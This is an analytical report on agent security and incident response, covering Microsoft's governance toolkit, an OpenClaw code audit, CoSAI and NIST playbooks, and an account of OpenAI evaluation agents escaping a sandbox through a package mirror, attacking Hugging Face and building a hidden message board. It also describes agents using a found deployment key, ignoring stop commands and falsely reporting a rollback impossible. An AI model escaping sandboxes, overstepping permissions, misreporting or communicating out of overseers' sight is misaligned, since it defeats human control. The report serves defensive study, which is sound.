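Credentials can outlast a task in the same way. If the agent receives an email token for one task and keeps it in the same session for later work, the toolkit does not track or revoke it. Microsoft recommends short-lived credentials from a separate secret manager.

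### What the arrangement covers and hides

A list of threat categories makes a team consider subjects it might otherwise skip. Microsoft had to fill in rows for repudiation and denial of service, and listed audit trails, replay tools and automatic cut-outs, whereas Docker says little about detecting failures. Microsoft's threat model also covers identity between agents, which a team with a single agent could ignore until it added another.

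The grid has a control in 23 of its 24 cells, but the Agent OS entries for prompt injection, capability escalation, data exfiltration and rogue behaviour are all forms of policy check by the same engine. If that engine has no policies loaded, it allows everything, and all four entries fail together. Agent OS then cannot provide the second line of defence that a reader of the grid might expect if another control fails.

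Microsoft discloses this in a table of ungoverned configurations, which covers having no policies loaded, running permissive mode in production, registering tools under names that the rules don't recognise, and importing the toolkit without configuring it. In the last case, a dashboard may show the agent as "governed" although no rule applies. Microsoft credits the finding to an outside security firm, Periculo, and recommends strict mode and two commands, `agt doctor` and `agt audit`, that check the real state. The threat model therefore explains what happens when a mitigation fails in these four configurations, but not when a kill switch doesn't work or a signing key is stolen.

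The threat model's rows share the assumption that every action reaches a policy engine with the right policy loaded. Giving that assumption its own row would make the dependence easier to see. To check the assumption, the harness could start each run by proposing a harmless call that the policy forbids, and stop if the call succeeds. If the assumption were false, a sandbox without credentials would limit the damage, and a log on a separate firewall could reveal the failure because it does not depend on the toolkit.

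Microsoft ranks the boundaries only in part and doesn't rank the threats. It calls the boundary between agent and tool the highest-risk, because a bypass there can lead to code execution, data loss or destructive actions. The list of residual risks includes both overly permissive policies and a mismatch in how different programming languages write an agent's identifier. Because of the mismatch, a rule written for agents in Python may not match agents in TypeScript. A team with one agent in one language can ignore that problem, whereas an overly permissive policy could undo all the other protections. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, similarly predicts that deciding who owns the policy files will give most teams more trouble than the enforcement engine.

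Some mitigations are weaker than their short names suggest. The "immutable audit trail" listed against repudiation records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but does not verify that the action succeeded. An investigator who finds an allowed deletion in the log still has to check whether the file is gone. Microsoft also lists filtering among the mitigations for prompt injection, but states that the toolkit does not detect indirect injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning. The policy check only limits what an injected agent can do.

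### A check inside the agent's own process

The toolkit is middleware, code that runs inside the agent's application, between its framework and its tools. A minimal setup takes three lines of Python to import the policy engine and load a directory of policies. Microsoft states that the toolkit does not provide operating-system or hardware isolation. Yet Cloud Wars, a technology news site, reports Microsoft's claim that blocking denied actions makes an agent "incapable of misbehaving", whereas rules in a prompt are only requests. That can be true only of actions that pass through the middleware, and only while nobody has altered it.

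The June 2026 threat model for Agent Assembly, another system for governing agents, starts from the opposite premise, that the agent's own process is untrusted. Like Microsoft's toolkit, Agent Assembly includes a software development kit (SDK), a library that runs inside the agent, but its threat model states that "any guarantee anchored in the SDK is not a guarantee". Whoever controls the process can remove the library, replace it with an old version or bypass it.

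How much of this applies to Microsoft's toolkit depends on which tools the agent has. A language model only proposes actions and does not control the process that runs it. If the agent can only look up orders and draft replies, it has to submit each call to the policy engine even when thoroughly injected, so a check inside the process works well. Agent Assembly's developers similarly describe an injected agent as cooperative in its code but hostile in its behaviour.

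When an agent has a tool that runs commands, the middleware checks only the original command. If the policy allows a command that starts a program, that program can change files or open network connections without further checks. If the program also runs under the same user account as the harness, with no sandbox between them, it may be able to change the policy files or the toolkit. Most coding agents need to run commands, if only for tests, so Agent Assembly's objection is correct for them unless the commands run in a separate sandbox.

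Agent Assembly keeps its policy on a central gateway, where the agent cannot edit it. The SDK makes a quick check, and a component outside the agent then scans every event again, regardless of what the SDK reported. A proxy applies the network rules to traffic. Probes in the operating system's kernel cover connections that bypass both the SDK and the proxy, but the developers describe these probes as observing traffic, not blocking it, so they would reveal such an agent but might not stop it. Agent Assembly denies any action that no policy covers, which is a safer default than Microsoft's.

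Moving the checks outside the process also creates new things to trust, including the gateway, the proxy and the host's kernel. Agent Assembly's threat model doesn't list residual risks, so readers have to work them out themselves, and Microsoft's document is more useful on that point.

Microsoft's and Agent Assembly's threat models both contain a STRIDE table, but the tables describe quite different threats. Under tampering, Microsoft lists somebody altering policies, logs or packages. Agent Assembly's developers list the agent forging a record or claiming that an earlier check cleared its data. Both tables use the same six categories, but Agent Assembly's team had already decided that the agent's process might be hostile, a decision that teams using STRIDE have to make themselves.

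A check inside the process is still useful because it has access to the tool's name and arguments, while a firewall may have only an address. It is also fast: Microsoft says one policy evaluation takes under 0.1 milliseconds. Microsoft recommends combining the toolkit with a filter on the model's inputs and outputs, validation in the application, and containers and network rules. Agentic AI's *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an independent summary, also mentions the recommendation to use separate containers. Following this advice brings a team close to Agent Assembly's position, with the important limits outside the agent, which installing the toolkit alone would not do.

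### Auditing the code that does the checking

All of these designs depend on the checking code working. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, tested that assumption on OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers and that can access their files, browser, stored credentials and messages. They audited its runtime, the code that builds prompts, selects tools, writes to memory and checks permissions. They evaluated only OpenClaw, although the title refers to agents in general. They name Nanobot as another example but leave testing it to later work.

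Zhang and colleagues used STRIDE to decide what to look for. They drew OpenClaw's data flows and asked what untrusted data crosses each boundary, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two. They dropped denial of service, which usually shows up only when software is running, and repudiation, which they considered a separate logging issue. They split tampering in two because untrusted text entering a prompt and untrusted data steering a tool involve different code. This left five boundaries, each with a yes-or-no question.

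| STRIDE category | What crosses the boundary | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Text on its way into a prompt or stored memory | Is it safe to place among trusted instructions? |
| Tampering | A value on its way to something that runs code or loads a skill | Is it safe to execute with this value? |
| Elevation of privilege | An action on a file or other local resource | Does the action stay within its permitted place and size? |
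| Information disclosure | A request, log entry or error message | Is it safe to send or record? |
| Spoofing | A caller asking for a function | May this caller use it? |

These questions are more useful to a programmer than the category names. "Information disclosure" could apply almost anywhere in an agent, but the fourth question applies to the lines that send a request or write a log entry. A reviewer can go to those lines and check whether any code addresses it. Microsoft's four boundaries are broad by comparison, and one of them covers every tool, from a file editor to a payment service.

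Zhang and colleagues then gathered the 602 security advisories published for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They kept the 446 for which they could recover the faulty source code; 12 of these were critical and 134 high in severity. The largest class, with 77 advisories, was authorisation bypass, in which the software fails to enforce who may do what. Path traversal, where software reaches files outside the intended directory, accounted for 31, and command injection for 30. The permission checks meant to contain an agent were therefore a leading source of faults. Zhang and colleagues add that every part of the runtime has the same privileges on the host, so nothing inside the runtime stops a fault in one part from affecting the others.

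They also wrote new rules for two standard code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, using only the 229 advisories published before April, and tested the rules on the 217 published later. Semgrep flagged 21.7% of the later advisories with its ordinary rules and 66.8% with the new ones. CodeQL went from 13.8% to 75.1%. This measure is generous because a scanner got credit for any warning in a file that the eventual fix changed, even if the warning concerned something else. But the same scoring applied to the ordinary rules, which flagged far fewer advisories, probably because their writers designed them for ordinary web applications.

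On OpenClaw's current code, the two scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. Zhang and colleagues inspected 25 from each and judged three of each 25 correct, or 12%. They counted a warning as correct if the code matched the rule's pattern, whether or not anyone could exploit it. The sample was spread across the rules, and the rules with the most warnings yielded no correct ones, so the overall proportion may be lower. The audit is good evidence that this layer needs review, but its rules are not yet practical for a small team to use.

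The scanners did worst where the right answer depended on what someone intended. When a list of forbidden items lacked an entry, the new rules caught at most half of the cases, because an incomplete list looks like a complete one. Microsoft's first residual risk, a policy that is valid in form but too permissive, poses the same problem. A program can confirm that the policy loads, but someone who knows what the agent is for has to read it to judge whether it allows too much.

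### What a threat model may leave out

No threat model covers everything, and published ones for agents differ in what they cover. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses attacks on the same agent from its start-up to its final actions. The table compares the paper's trust assumptions with those of Jin and colleagues for Agentao and Yang for AgentTrust.

| Threat model | Trusted | Outside its scope |
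|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, by Deng and colleagues | The agent's core, the host's hardware and operating system, standard cryptography, the model's weights and the systems that run it | Attacks on the weights, hardware side channels, network-level denial of service, social engineering outside the agent's channels |
| Agentao, by Jin and colleagues | The host application and the enforcement mechanism, with an operating system that behaves as documented | A compromised host, attacks during training, general resistance to jailbreaks, misbehaviour by a service after an authorised request |
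| AgentTrust, by Yang | The interceptor, which runs in the agent's process | An attacker who controls the runtime, compromise of the operating system's sandbox, side channels, malicious retraining of the model |

All three trust the code that carries out or checks the agent's actions. This assumption is hard to accept fully for OpenClaw, because the core that Deng and colleagues trust manages memory and organises execution, and Zhang and colleagues found published faults in code that appears to do much the same work. Deng and colleagues can still study malicious plugins and web pages under this assumption, but their analysis cannot show how OpenClaw fares when its core is faulty.

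Yang's assumption fits AgentTrust's purpose better, because AgentTrust is mainly for accidental harm and common forms of disguised commands. An agent that deletes the wrong directory by mistake has no reason to attack the interceptor first. Yang also requires that an action go to review, instead of being allowed, when there is an internal failure such as an error in the interceptor. Yang expects a sandbox as well when hostile users share a machine.

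What a threat model excludes also affects which vulnerability reports a company acts on. In February 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, rejected a report from Cato Networks (2026). By Cato's account, the reason was that Cursor's threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, even ordinary ones. Anti-Abuse reports that Cursor reopened the case after Cato escalated it, and shipped fixes in version 3.0. MITRE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) lists one of the flaws as critical and links to Cursor's advisory.

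An exclusion is fair if users can see it before they rely on the product, somebody else covers the risk, and the product still does what it mainly promises. Microsoft's exclusion of robots and other physical machines clearly meets all three conditions. Microsoft lists it in the published limitations, makers of robots have their own safety systems, and users don't expect a policy engine for tool calls to control physical machines. The exclusion of operating-system isolation is fair only for a team that supplies the isolation itself. Without isolation, a coding agent could run a program to do what the policy forbids it to do through a tool, and the promise reported by Cloud Wars would not hold.

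Cursor explained its general position when it replied to a different report, by the security company Mindgard. *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* describes a "shared responsibility model" in which customers choose their repositories, outside content and MCP servers, and Cursor provides controls to help manage the risk. Cursor ruled Mindgard's report outside its bug bounty, which pays researchers for finding flaws, but took responsibility for not replying promptly and had changed the software by August 2026. A bounty can reasonably cover less than a threat model, since a company may fix problems it does not pay researchers to find. Cursor also pointed to an existing setting that restricts untrusted folders, which administrators can enforce across a company.

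Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* counters that responsibility can be shared only where the trust boundary is visible. That is a fair demand, but visibility would not be enough for MCP servers. A customer who connects a project tracker has no practical way to vet every ticket that other people write in it, yet Cursor's exclusion left that text to the customer. NIST's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) also classifies the flaw as a failure to keep file access within a restricted directory, and Cursor was responsible for enforcing that limit no matter who wrote the text that reached the agent.

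## The Coalition for Secure AI's framework: what a response plan covers

An incident-response plan has to cover whatever the threat model excludes, and CoSAI's framework is a template for such a plan. Editors from Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and several other companies compiled it for systems that use language models, including agents. CoSAI says the framework follows the six functions of NIST's Revision 3, but the framework groups most of its steps under the four phases of the older guide. This probably doesn't hurt responders, because the phases follow the order in which a team has to act.

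### The four phases, applied to an agent

Preparation begins with an inventory of every model in production, with its owner, its data and how critical it is. CoSAI adds tools, programming interfaces, outside connectors and data sources. These matter more for agents, because two agents running on the same model can have very different powers. Neither list includes credentials, so a team has to inventory them itself. It should also write playbooks, agree on thresholds for declaring an incident, arrange emergency access, and practise restoring from backups. CoSAI suggests a discussion exercise every quarter, with a different scenario each time.

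Detection depends on telemetry, the records a system produces as it runs. For agents, CoSAI wants logs of each step, each tool call with its arguments, each retry and each message to an MCP server. Every record includes the time, the identity of the user or machine that acted, and a session number that lets investigators connect events across services. CoSAI asks for authorisation events in general, but its suggested fields don't include the permission decision for each call, which Jin and colleagues treat as essential. Alerts may come from unusual usage, user complaints, people who review samples, or language models that flag suspicious exchanges. CoSAI asks for strong security controls on those models, which is sensible because they read the same hostile text as the agent. Staff then confirm that an incident has occurred, work out which components and data it affects, and set a priority.

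To contain an incident involving an agent, CoSAI advises disabling tools, tightening authorisation and checking that the agent has only the permissions it needs. Disabling tools is a good early step because a model without them can only produce text. A team may also isolate a component, require a person to approve actions, or roll back to an earlier model. Rolling back helps if a new version caused the behaviour, but it doesn't fix permissions that were already too broad.

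The advice on keys is scattered. CoSAI's quick-start guide lists revoking leaked keys as a way to contain an incident, its summary puts key rotation under eradication and recovery, and its detailed table of containment steps omits credentials. A responder working from that table might disable the agent's tools but leave a live token that a background program started by the agent could still use. The guide's advice to revoke "leaked" keys also misses the case where an agent misuses its own valid token. A team adapting the framework should put revocation among the first containment steps and apply it to every credential the run could use.

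Eradication means finding and removing the root cause, for instance by deleting poisoned data or correcting the system prompt. Recovery may involve restoring an earlier state of the agent and removing unsafe entries from its memory. CoSAI recommends a gradual return to service under closer monitoring, with leaders approving the key stages. Its tests before restart include penetration testing, attempts to reproduce the attack, and checks of the model's robustness and bias. Penetration testing may find a hole in the sandbox, but the list has no specific check that the logs and the off switch work.

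*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a US government document from October 2026, is better on this point. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and one of its ten voluntary practices is to verify containment before agents resume. The operator should confirm that monitors, logging, lists of permitted destinations and shutdown mechanisms all work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An executive order made "super intelligence", or SI, the US government's new official term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

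The last phase is a review, which CoSAI schedules within one to two weeks of the incident's resolution. The reviewers decide whether the cause was a design flaw, a badly implemented control, an operational failure or a new attack technique. They then assign each improvement an owner and a deadline, and update the playbooks and the threat model. If other agents share the fault, the team should fix them without waiting for the review.

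### Who declares an incident and who stops the model

CoSAI assigns roles with a responsibility matrix. For each activity, the matrix lists who does the work (responsible), who has final authority (accountable), who gives advice, and who is only kept informed. The incident commander, who leads the response, is accountable for most activities.

| Activity | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
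|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | AI or machine-learning engineer | Incident commander | Nobody | Legal and compliance; communications |
| Take the model offline | AI or machine-learning engineer | Incident commander | Legal and compliance | Communications |
| Communicate outside the organisation | Communications | Legal and compliance | Incident commander | AI or machine-learning engineer |

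The engineer is both responsible and accountable for the technical investigation, so the person who built the agent may judge what went wrong with it. CoSAI offers the matrix as an example to adapt, and a small company might ask an engineer from another team to check the findings.

A matrix like this doesn't settle whether an engineer who sees an agent deleting files at night may take the model offline before reaching the commander or a lawyer. CoSAI separately tells organisations to clarify who has authority to disable a system or roll it back, but leaves the choice to them. For agents, the engineer on duty should be allowed to act first and inform the commander and lawyers afterwards.

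The matrix also lacks rows for smaller actions, such as stopping one run, disabling one tool or revoking one token, and for restoring service. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Robert Saul of AWS discussed the choice between killing an agent mid-task, rolling back the model, and isolating a document store that other systems need (his abstract is in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*). Taking a model offline may interrupt every product that uses it, so people will hesitate to do it. Stopping one run is less disruptive but can still do harm. For example, an agent stopped between deleting old records and writing their replacements leaves a gap that somebody has to repair. The plan should therefore name a person who knows what each agent's unfinished work looks like.

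Some response steps require another company to act. A customer of a hosted model can stop sending it requests, but cannot take it offline or read the provider's internal logs. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness and the security of its servers, and customers responsible for prompts, filtering in their own applications, and detecting incidents. It calls for contracts that define each side's duties in an incident. Participants in the NIST workshop also called for stronger contract terms on vendors' duties and incident notices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A small customer may have little power to negotiate such terms, but it can at least find out how long its provider keeps logs and whom to call.

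### Following the prompt-injection playbook

CoSAI gives every playbook six parts:

- The incident type describes what the playbook is for.
- Detection lists the alerts and reports that reveal such an incident.
- Triage and severity sets out how to judge its seriousness and whom to notify.
- Containment steps are a checklist of immediate actions.
- Eradication and recovery procedures explain how to fix the cause and restore the system.
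- The communication plan contains messages approved in advance for people inside and outside the organisation.

In the sample playbook for prompt injection, a scanner checks user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns. If it finds nothing, the playbook ends. If it finds an injection, the next step depends on where the text was. If a user entered it, the team suspends the session and a person reviews the prompt history. If it was in retrieved content, as in the earlier example of library documentation that tells AI systems to email out a settings file, the team filters the documents or ranks them lower. If it was in the agent's configuration, the team takes the agent offline and starts a security review. The last steps in all three cases are to alert the security operations centre and log the incident.

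The documentation counts as retrieved content, so the team would filter it and let the run continue. That is enough if the scanner caught the text before the model received it. Otherwise, the instruction may still be in the agent's context, and the agent may have already sent the email. The playbook has no steps for checking what the agent did, revoking a password stored in the settings file, judging severity, notifying anyone outside the organization, or approving a restart. It also doesn't cover recovery, so a team has to take those steps from CoSAI's general workflow.

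Some of the other samples are more complete. The memory-injection sample includes deleting the malicious entries and, if necessary, resetting the agent. The sample for stolen cloud credentials includes isolating the affected machine, disabling its keys, auditing permissions, checking storage logs for data theft, and notifying regulators and customers. A team could come close to covering the six parts by combining steps from these with the prompt-injection playbook.

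CoSAI presents the playbooks in a machine-readable form and describes CACAO, a standard that lets software run them automatically. But five of the six samples, including the one for prompt injection, use a "decision" step that isn't in the framework's own list of CACAO step types. These samples are safer to use as outlines for people than to load into a response system.

### Evidence and a fast shutdown

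Investigators need to reconstruct what the agent received, what the model proposed and what actually happened. CoSAI particularly emphasizes the model's raw output, because running the model again may produce a different result. The table combines CoSAI's forensic advice with its lists of evidence and log fields.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| System prompt, user prompts and model settings | The agent's task and standing instructions |
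| Retrieved documents and web pages | Whether outside text could have influenced the model |
| Raw model output | What the model proposed, including actions that never ran |
| Tool calls, with logs from the services that received them | Which actions took place and whether they succeeded |
| Stored memory and the document index | Whether an earlier entry affected this run or could affect the next |
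| Versions of the model, system prompt and configuration | Which model and rules applied at the time |

CoSAI doesn't list the permission policy separately, but a team with a policy engine should save the exact policy file along with the configuration. Because storage is finite, the team should decide how long to keep each record when it designs the system. A model that analyses logs may follow instructions an attacker has injected into them. CoSAI warns that attackers may target AI tools that analyse evidence, and suggests running them in isolation.

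Preserving these records can conflict with stopping the agent quickly. CoSAI calls for forensic copies before containment, but an agent that is deleting files will keep deleting them while responders make the copies. For systems with memory, CoSAI's containment steps include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which destroys some of the records investigators need if nobody has copied them first. CoSAI tells responders to contain an incident without destroying evidence, but offers no order of actions that would achieve both.

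AI Investigations' *First Hours*, a playbook last reviewed in June 2026, does offer one. It covers the first four hours after somebody learns that an agent is doing harm, and assumes that the responder may be alone, at three in the morning, with no background in machine learning. The responder takes the least destructive action that stops the harm, from this list:

1. Revoke the agent's credentials and sessions at the services that accept them.
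2. Disconnect the agent from the network.
3. Suspend the process, which freezes it with its memory intact.
4. Kill the process or switch off the machine, after capturing the screen if possible.

This order removes most of the conflict. An agent without valid credentials can no longer send email or change a cloud account, but its process keeps running with its context intact. It can still damage files on its own machine, so a responder who sees that happening should go straight to suspending it. Suspending or killing the process does not stop scheduled tasks, other agents or cloud jobs it started elsewhere. AI Investigations tells the responder to search for these separately.

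Killing an agent's process can destroy evidence, and how much depends on the harness. If the context exists only in the process's memory, the kill may erase the best explanation of what happened. If the harness writes every prompt, output and tool result to storage outside the sandbox, little is lost, and the responder can kill the process without much hesitation. Such a log therefore helps with containment as well as investigation.

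The responder next saves evidence in order of how soon it will disappear. The live session and process memory come first, followed by local files, the model provider's logs, and records at the services the agent used. Some providers may delete logs within 30 days, so AI Investigations recommends asking providers on the first day to keep the relevant logs. Witnesses write down their own accounts before they discuss the incident.

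Responders should also avoid asking the agent to explain itself at this stage. AI Investigations cites an incident on the coding platform Replit in which an agent claimed that it had "panicked" and that a rollback was impossible. The claim about the rollback was false, and a responder who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. Commands to stop are unreliable for similar reasons. In another case, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting email despite repeated commands to stop, until its operator killed the process at the machine.

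The advice to watch an agent for 60 seconds before intervening, while harm is still spreading, is doubtful. AI Investigations suggests this where it is safe, because the agent's actions are evidence, but an agent can send or delete a great deal in a minute, and good logs would record the same actions. *First Hours* also stops well before recovery and doesn't divide up roles. Its developers say it is not yet battle-tested, so its order of steps is a reasoned proposal with some support from past cases.

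### An agent that exceeds its authority without an attacker

Suppose the developer's agent has fixed the date test but has no permission to publish the result. It finds a deployment key in the repository and uses it to publish the fix. Nobody planted an instruction, stole a password or altered the model.

Of the 20 incident types in CoSAI's table, only "Rogue Agentic AI" clearly covers this. CoSAI defines it as an agent taking unexpected actions and gives the example of an agent that closes a curtain after a user says "thanks". It doesn't explain why the agent did so, which could be a malfunction or an instruction someone hid earlier. The example is also so mild that a responder may not connect it with an unauthorised release.

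The section on agents divides an agent into ten components and matches each with techniques from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The threats it describes involve someone exploiting, poisoning or manipulating a component. The recommended mitigations, such as limits on actions, sandboxed tools and audits of what ran, would still help with the deployment key, because they work regardless of why the agent acts.

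The response procedures fit the case less well. All six sample playbooks and all five case studies concern attacks. The prompt-injection scanner would find nothing in this run, so the prompt-injection playbook would end at its first decision. Under CoSAI's framework, staff classify the incident by attack category during triage and later try to identify the actor behind it. A team following these steps could spend hours looking for an attacker who doesn't exist.

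The omission partly follows from CoSAI's remit, which is to protect AI systems against unauthorised access, tampering and misuse. A note near the end of the document places safety outside the project's scope. That choice is legitimate, but the note belongs at the beginning, especially because the summary lists unexpected outputs and bias among the incidents to prepare for. A team that adopts the framework can keep its telemetry, tool shutdown and a revised role matrix, but needs to add a seventh playbook that starts from an action outside the agent's task rather than from a suspicious prompt.

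*First Hours* handles the case better because the responder contains the harm before looking for its cause. The responder then weighs five hypotheses: a malfunction, manipulation from outside, an agent pursuing a goal that nobody requested, an operator's mistake, or a false report. More than one may be true. The deployment key would suggest both that the agent took a course of action nobody requested and that a careless operator left the key in the repository. AI Investigations has the responder note what evidence would distinguish the hypotheses, which helps prevent settling on the most dramatic one.

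A third playbook, from a group led by CISA, guides companies in voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and explains what the agency may do with it. CISA published this JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, and about 150 specialists contributed through two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, distinguishes such sharing from response in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing exchange for collective learning, whereas incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority. A company might use CISA's playbook to warn others about an attack, but it would need another document to specify who stops its own agent.

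CISA's playbook also leaves it unclear whether an agent that oversteps without an attacker involved counts as an incident. It defines an AI cybersecurity incident as something that endangers, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, connected systems or their information. An agent that publishes with a key it found may damage the integrity of a release, but lawyers could argue over whether a company's own software acted without lawful authority. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists roles that AI can have in an incident, such as a target, a deceiver or a force multiplier for an attacker or defender. It marks only the target as meeting the definition, and it lists no role for an agent that oversteps on its own.

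*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, which found that 95% were unintentional. The figure can't be applied directly to current agents, because the incidents are older and include discrimination and user error. Press reports may also miss attacks that companies kept quiet. Still, the figure suggests that a library containing only attack playbooks will leave many real incidents uncovered.

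### What NIST has produced in 2026

NIST began addressing this gap at its May workshop, which more than 400 people joined. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, and harm from misuse or malfunction. The second category includes reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. They planned separate work on each category, with work on the second focusing on national security and public safety.

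Speakers argued that AI does not need an entirely new kind of response. In his abstract for NIST, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that the old incident-response lifecycle still applies but that agents expose a weakness in each phase. Detection has to include signals from the model's reasoning. Containment has to restrict what the agent may do, because blocking one part of a network may leave it with access elsewhere. Recovery has to repair the software and produce evidence for the people who oversee the system, and investigators need records that someone arranged to capture before the incident. CoSAI's telemetry largely meets the need for records, but its patchy treatment of credentials leaves a serious gap in containment.

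The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA call the missing case an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be explicit or implicit, so responders can declare an incident without first finding a written rule. The deployment key case would probably qualify, although "significant" is open to argument. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies also define near-misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without becoming one. Recording near-misses would let a team fix a weak boundary before it causes harm.

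"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so actions caused by prompt injection don't count. The distinction helps with statistics and with deciding what to fix, but responders shouldn't base their first response on it, because they may not know for days whether a web page influenced the agent. In either case, they should revoke the credentials, stop the run and save the context, then classify the incident once they have evidence.

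The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to The Vanguard USA, they include a shutdown policy that also covers failed or altered monitors. They also include canaries, markers that reveal when an agent has gone outside its permitted area. A company that only uses a coding agent can borrow both ideas, but it cannot preserve the weights of a model it rents.

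In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the May meeting and listed an update of SP 800-61 among the areas for future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST also plans to examine how logging should change. General guidance on agents that exceed their authority would fit naturally in Part B, but NIST has not yet committed to writing that part.

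## OpenAI's evaluation sandbox: the assumptions that failed in July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI exceeded their authority without an attacker directing them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software, and the agents under test gained access to the public internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other services and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

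OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, but several of the weaknesses behind it, such as a shared credential, are familiar from ordinary computer security.

### The environment as OpenAI designed it

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the tasks in a research environment it also used to train models. Each run had its own container, which could include a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages.

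OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container, and the network rules varied by task. Some runs could browse the web through a central cache that enforced restrictions. ExploitGym runs had no direct internet access and could use the network only to install packages. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described this as "a highly isolated environment".

The packages came from JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory keeps copies of packages from public registries, so the containers did not have to contact those registries. OpenAI expected this to reduce outside access and make installation more reliable. Artifactory itself could reach the internet because it had to fetch the packages.

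OpenAI also switched off its production classifiers, which normally stop a model from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. It wanted to measure the most that a model could do, and a blocked attempt reveals little about skill. The runs also lacked the system prompts that OpenAI uses in its products, the second model that reviews risky tool calls, and the monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). The argument for switching off the classifiers doesn't apply to the monitors, because a monitor that only alerts a person could have run without changing any agent's score.

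OpenAI says it designed the network controls to address three risks: uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little ability to see what a model did on the network and attribute it. None of these explicitly covers what agents might do to the services inside the environment or to each other. OpenAI says the controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

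### A reconstruction of the threat model

OpenAI's report does not include a threat model from before the incident, so the table below lists six assumptions inferred from OpenAI's description of the design.

| Boundary | Implied assumption | Part of the design that depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to internet | Blocking direct access blocks all access. | ExploitGym runs had no direct connection, but could contact a service that had one. |
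| Sandbox to package service | The package service only delivers packages. | Sandboxes could use the service even when everything else was off limits. |
| Log-in to the package service | Many runs can safely share one credential. | OpenAI gave the same credential to many runs. |
| One run to another | Separate runs are independent. | Each run had its own container, but many runs used the same package service. |
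| Task to agent | Agents can solve the tasks as intended. | Agents could work on a task for days, with no approved way to report that it was impossible. |
| Model to tools | A model under test stays within its task. | The instructions ruled out other methods, but no monitor checked whether agents obeyed. |

### The package service as a way out

OpenAI's network controls blocked direct connections as designed, including one agent's attempt to reach the internet from its sandbox. A check like the one described earlier, in which a script tries a forbidden address before each run, would have passed. But the agents reached the internet indirectly, through Artifactory, which the sandboxes could contact and which could itself contact the internet.

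The security company Rapid7 argues that package mirrors and similar services become part of the security boundary when they sit between a capable agent and the internet. OpenAI seems to have treated its package service, Artifactory, mainly as a convenience that also reduced risk. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. But a design is fragile if it depends on a large piece of third-party software having no unknown flaws. A separate firewall that let Artifactory contact only a few package registries would have greatly limited what the agents could reach.

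An empty sandbox would not have helped much either, because the agents were attacking a third party with credentials that other people had exposed online. A threat model for such a test should therefore list third parties' systems among the assets to protect.

The assumption that the package service only delivered packages failed separately. Agents could also write to Artifactory, and other agents could see what they wrote. In May, during training runs, agents began leaving notes there asking for missing files, and the notes grew into a message board.

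Much of what is known about the board comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The part of Artifactory that served as the main board in July held about 20 million entries, of which around 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent each other. From a sample of the rest, METR estimates that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use of the service. OpenAI was relying on Artifactory to keep its users' activity separate, but METR understands that JFrog did not explicitly design it to do this or to stop users communicating.

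The packages were also at risk of tampering. A service that supplies software to every sandbox belongs to the trusted computing base, because whoever controls it can change what all of them run. Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory in June and again in July. They once replaced a trusted item in its store with their own, although OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the replacement. The agents' heavy traffic also made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July.

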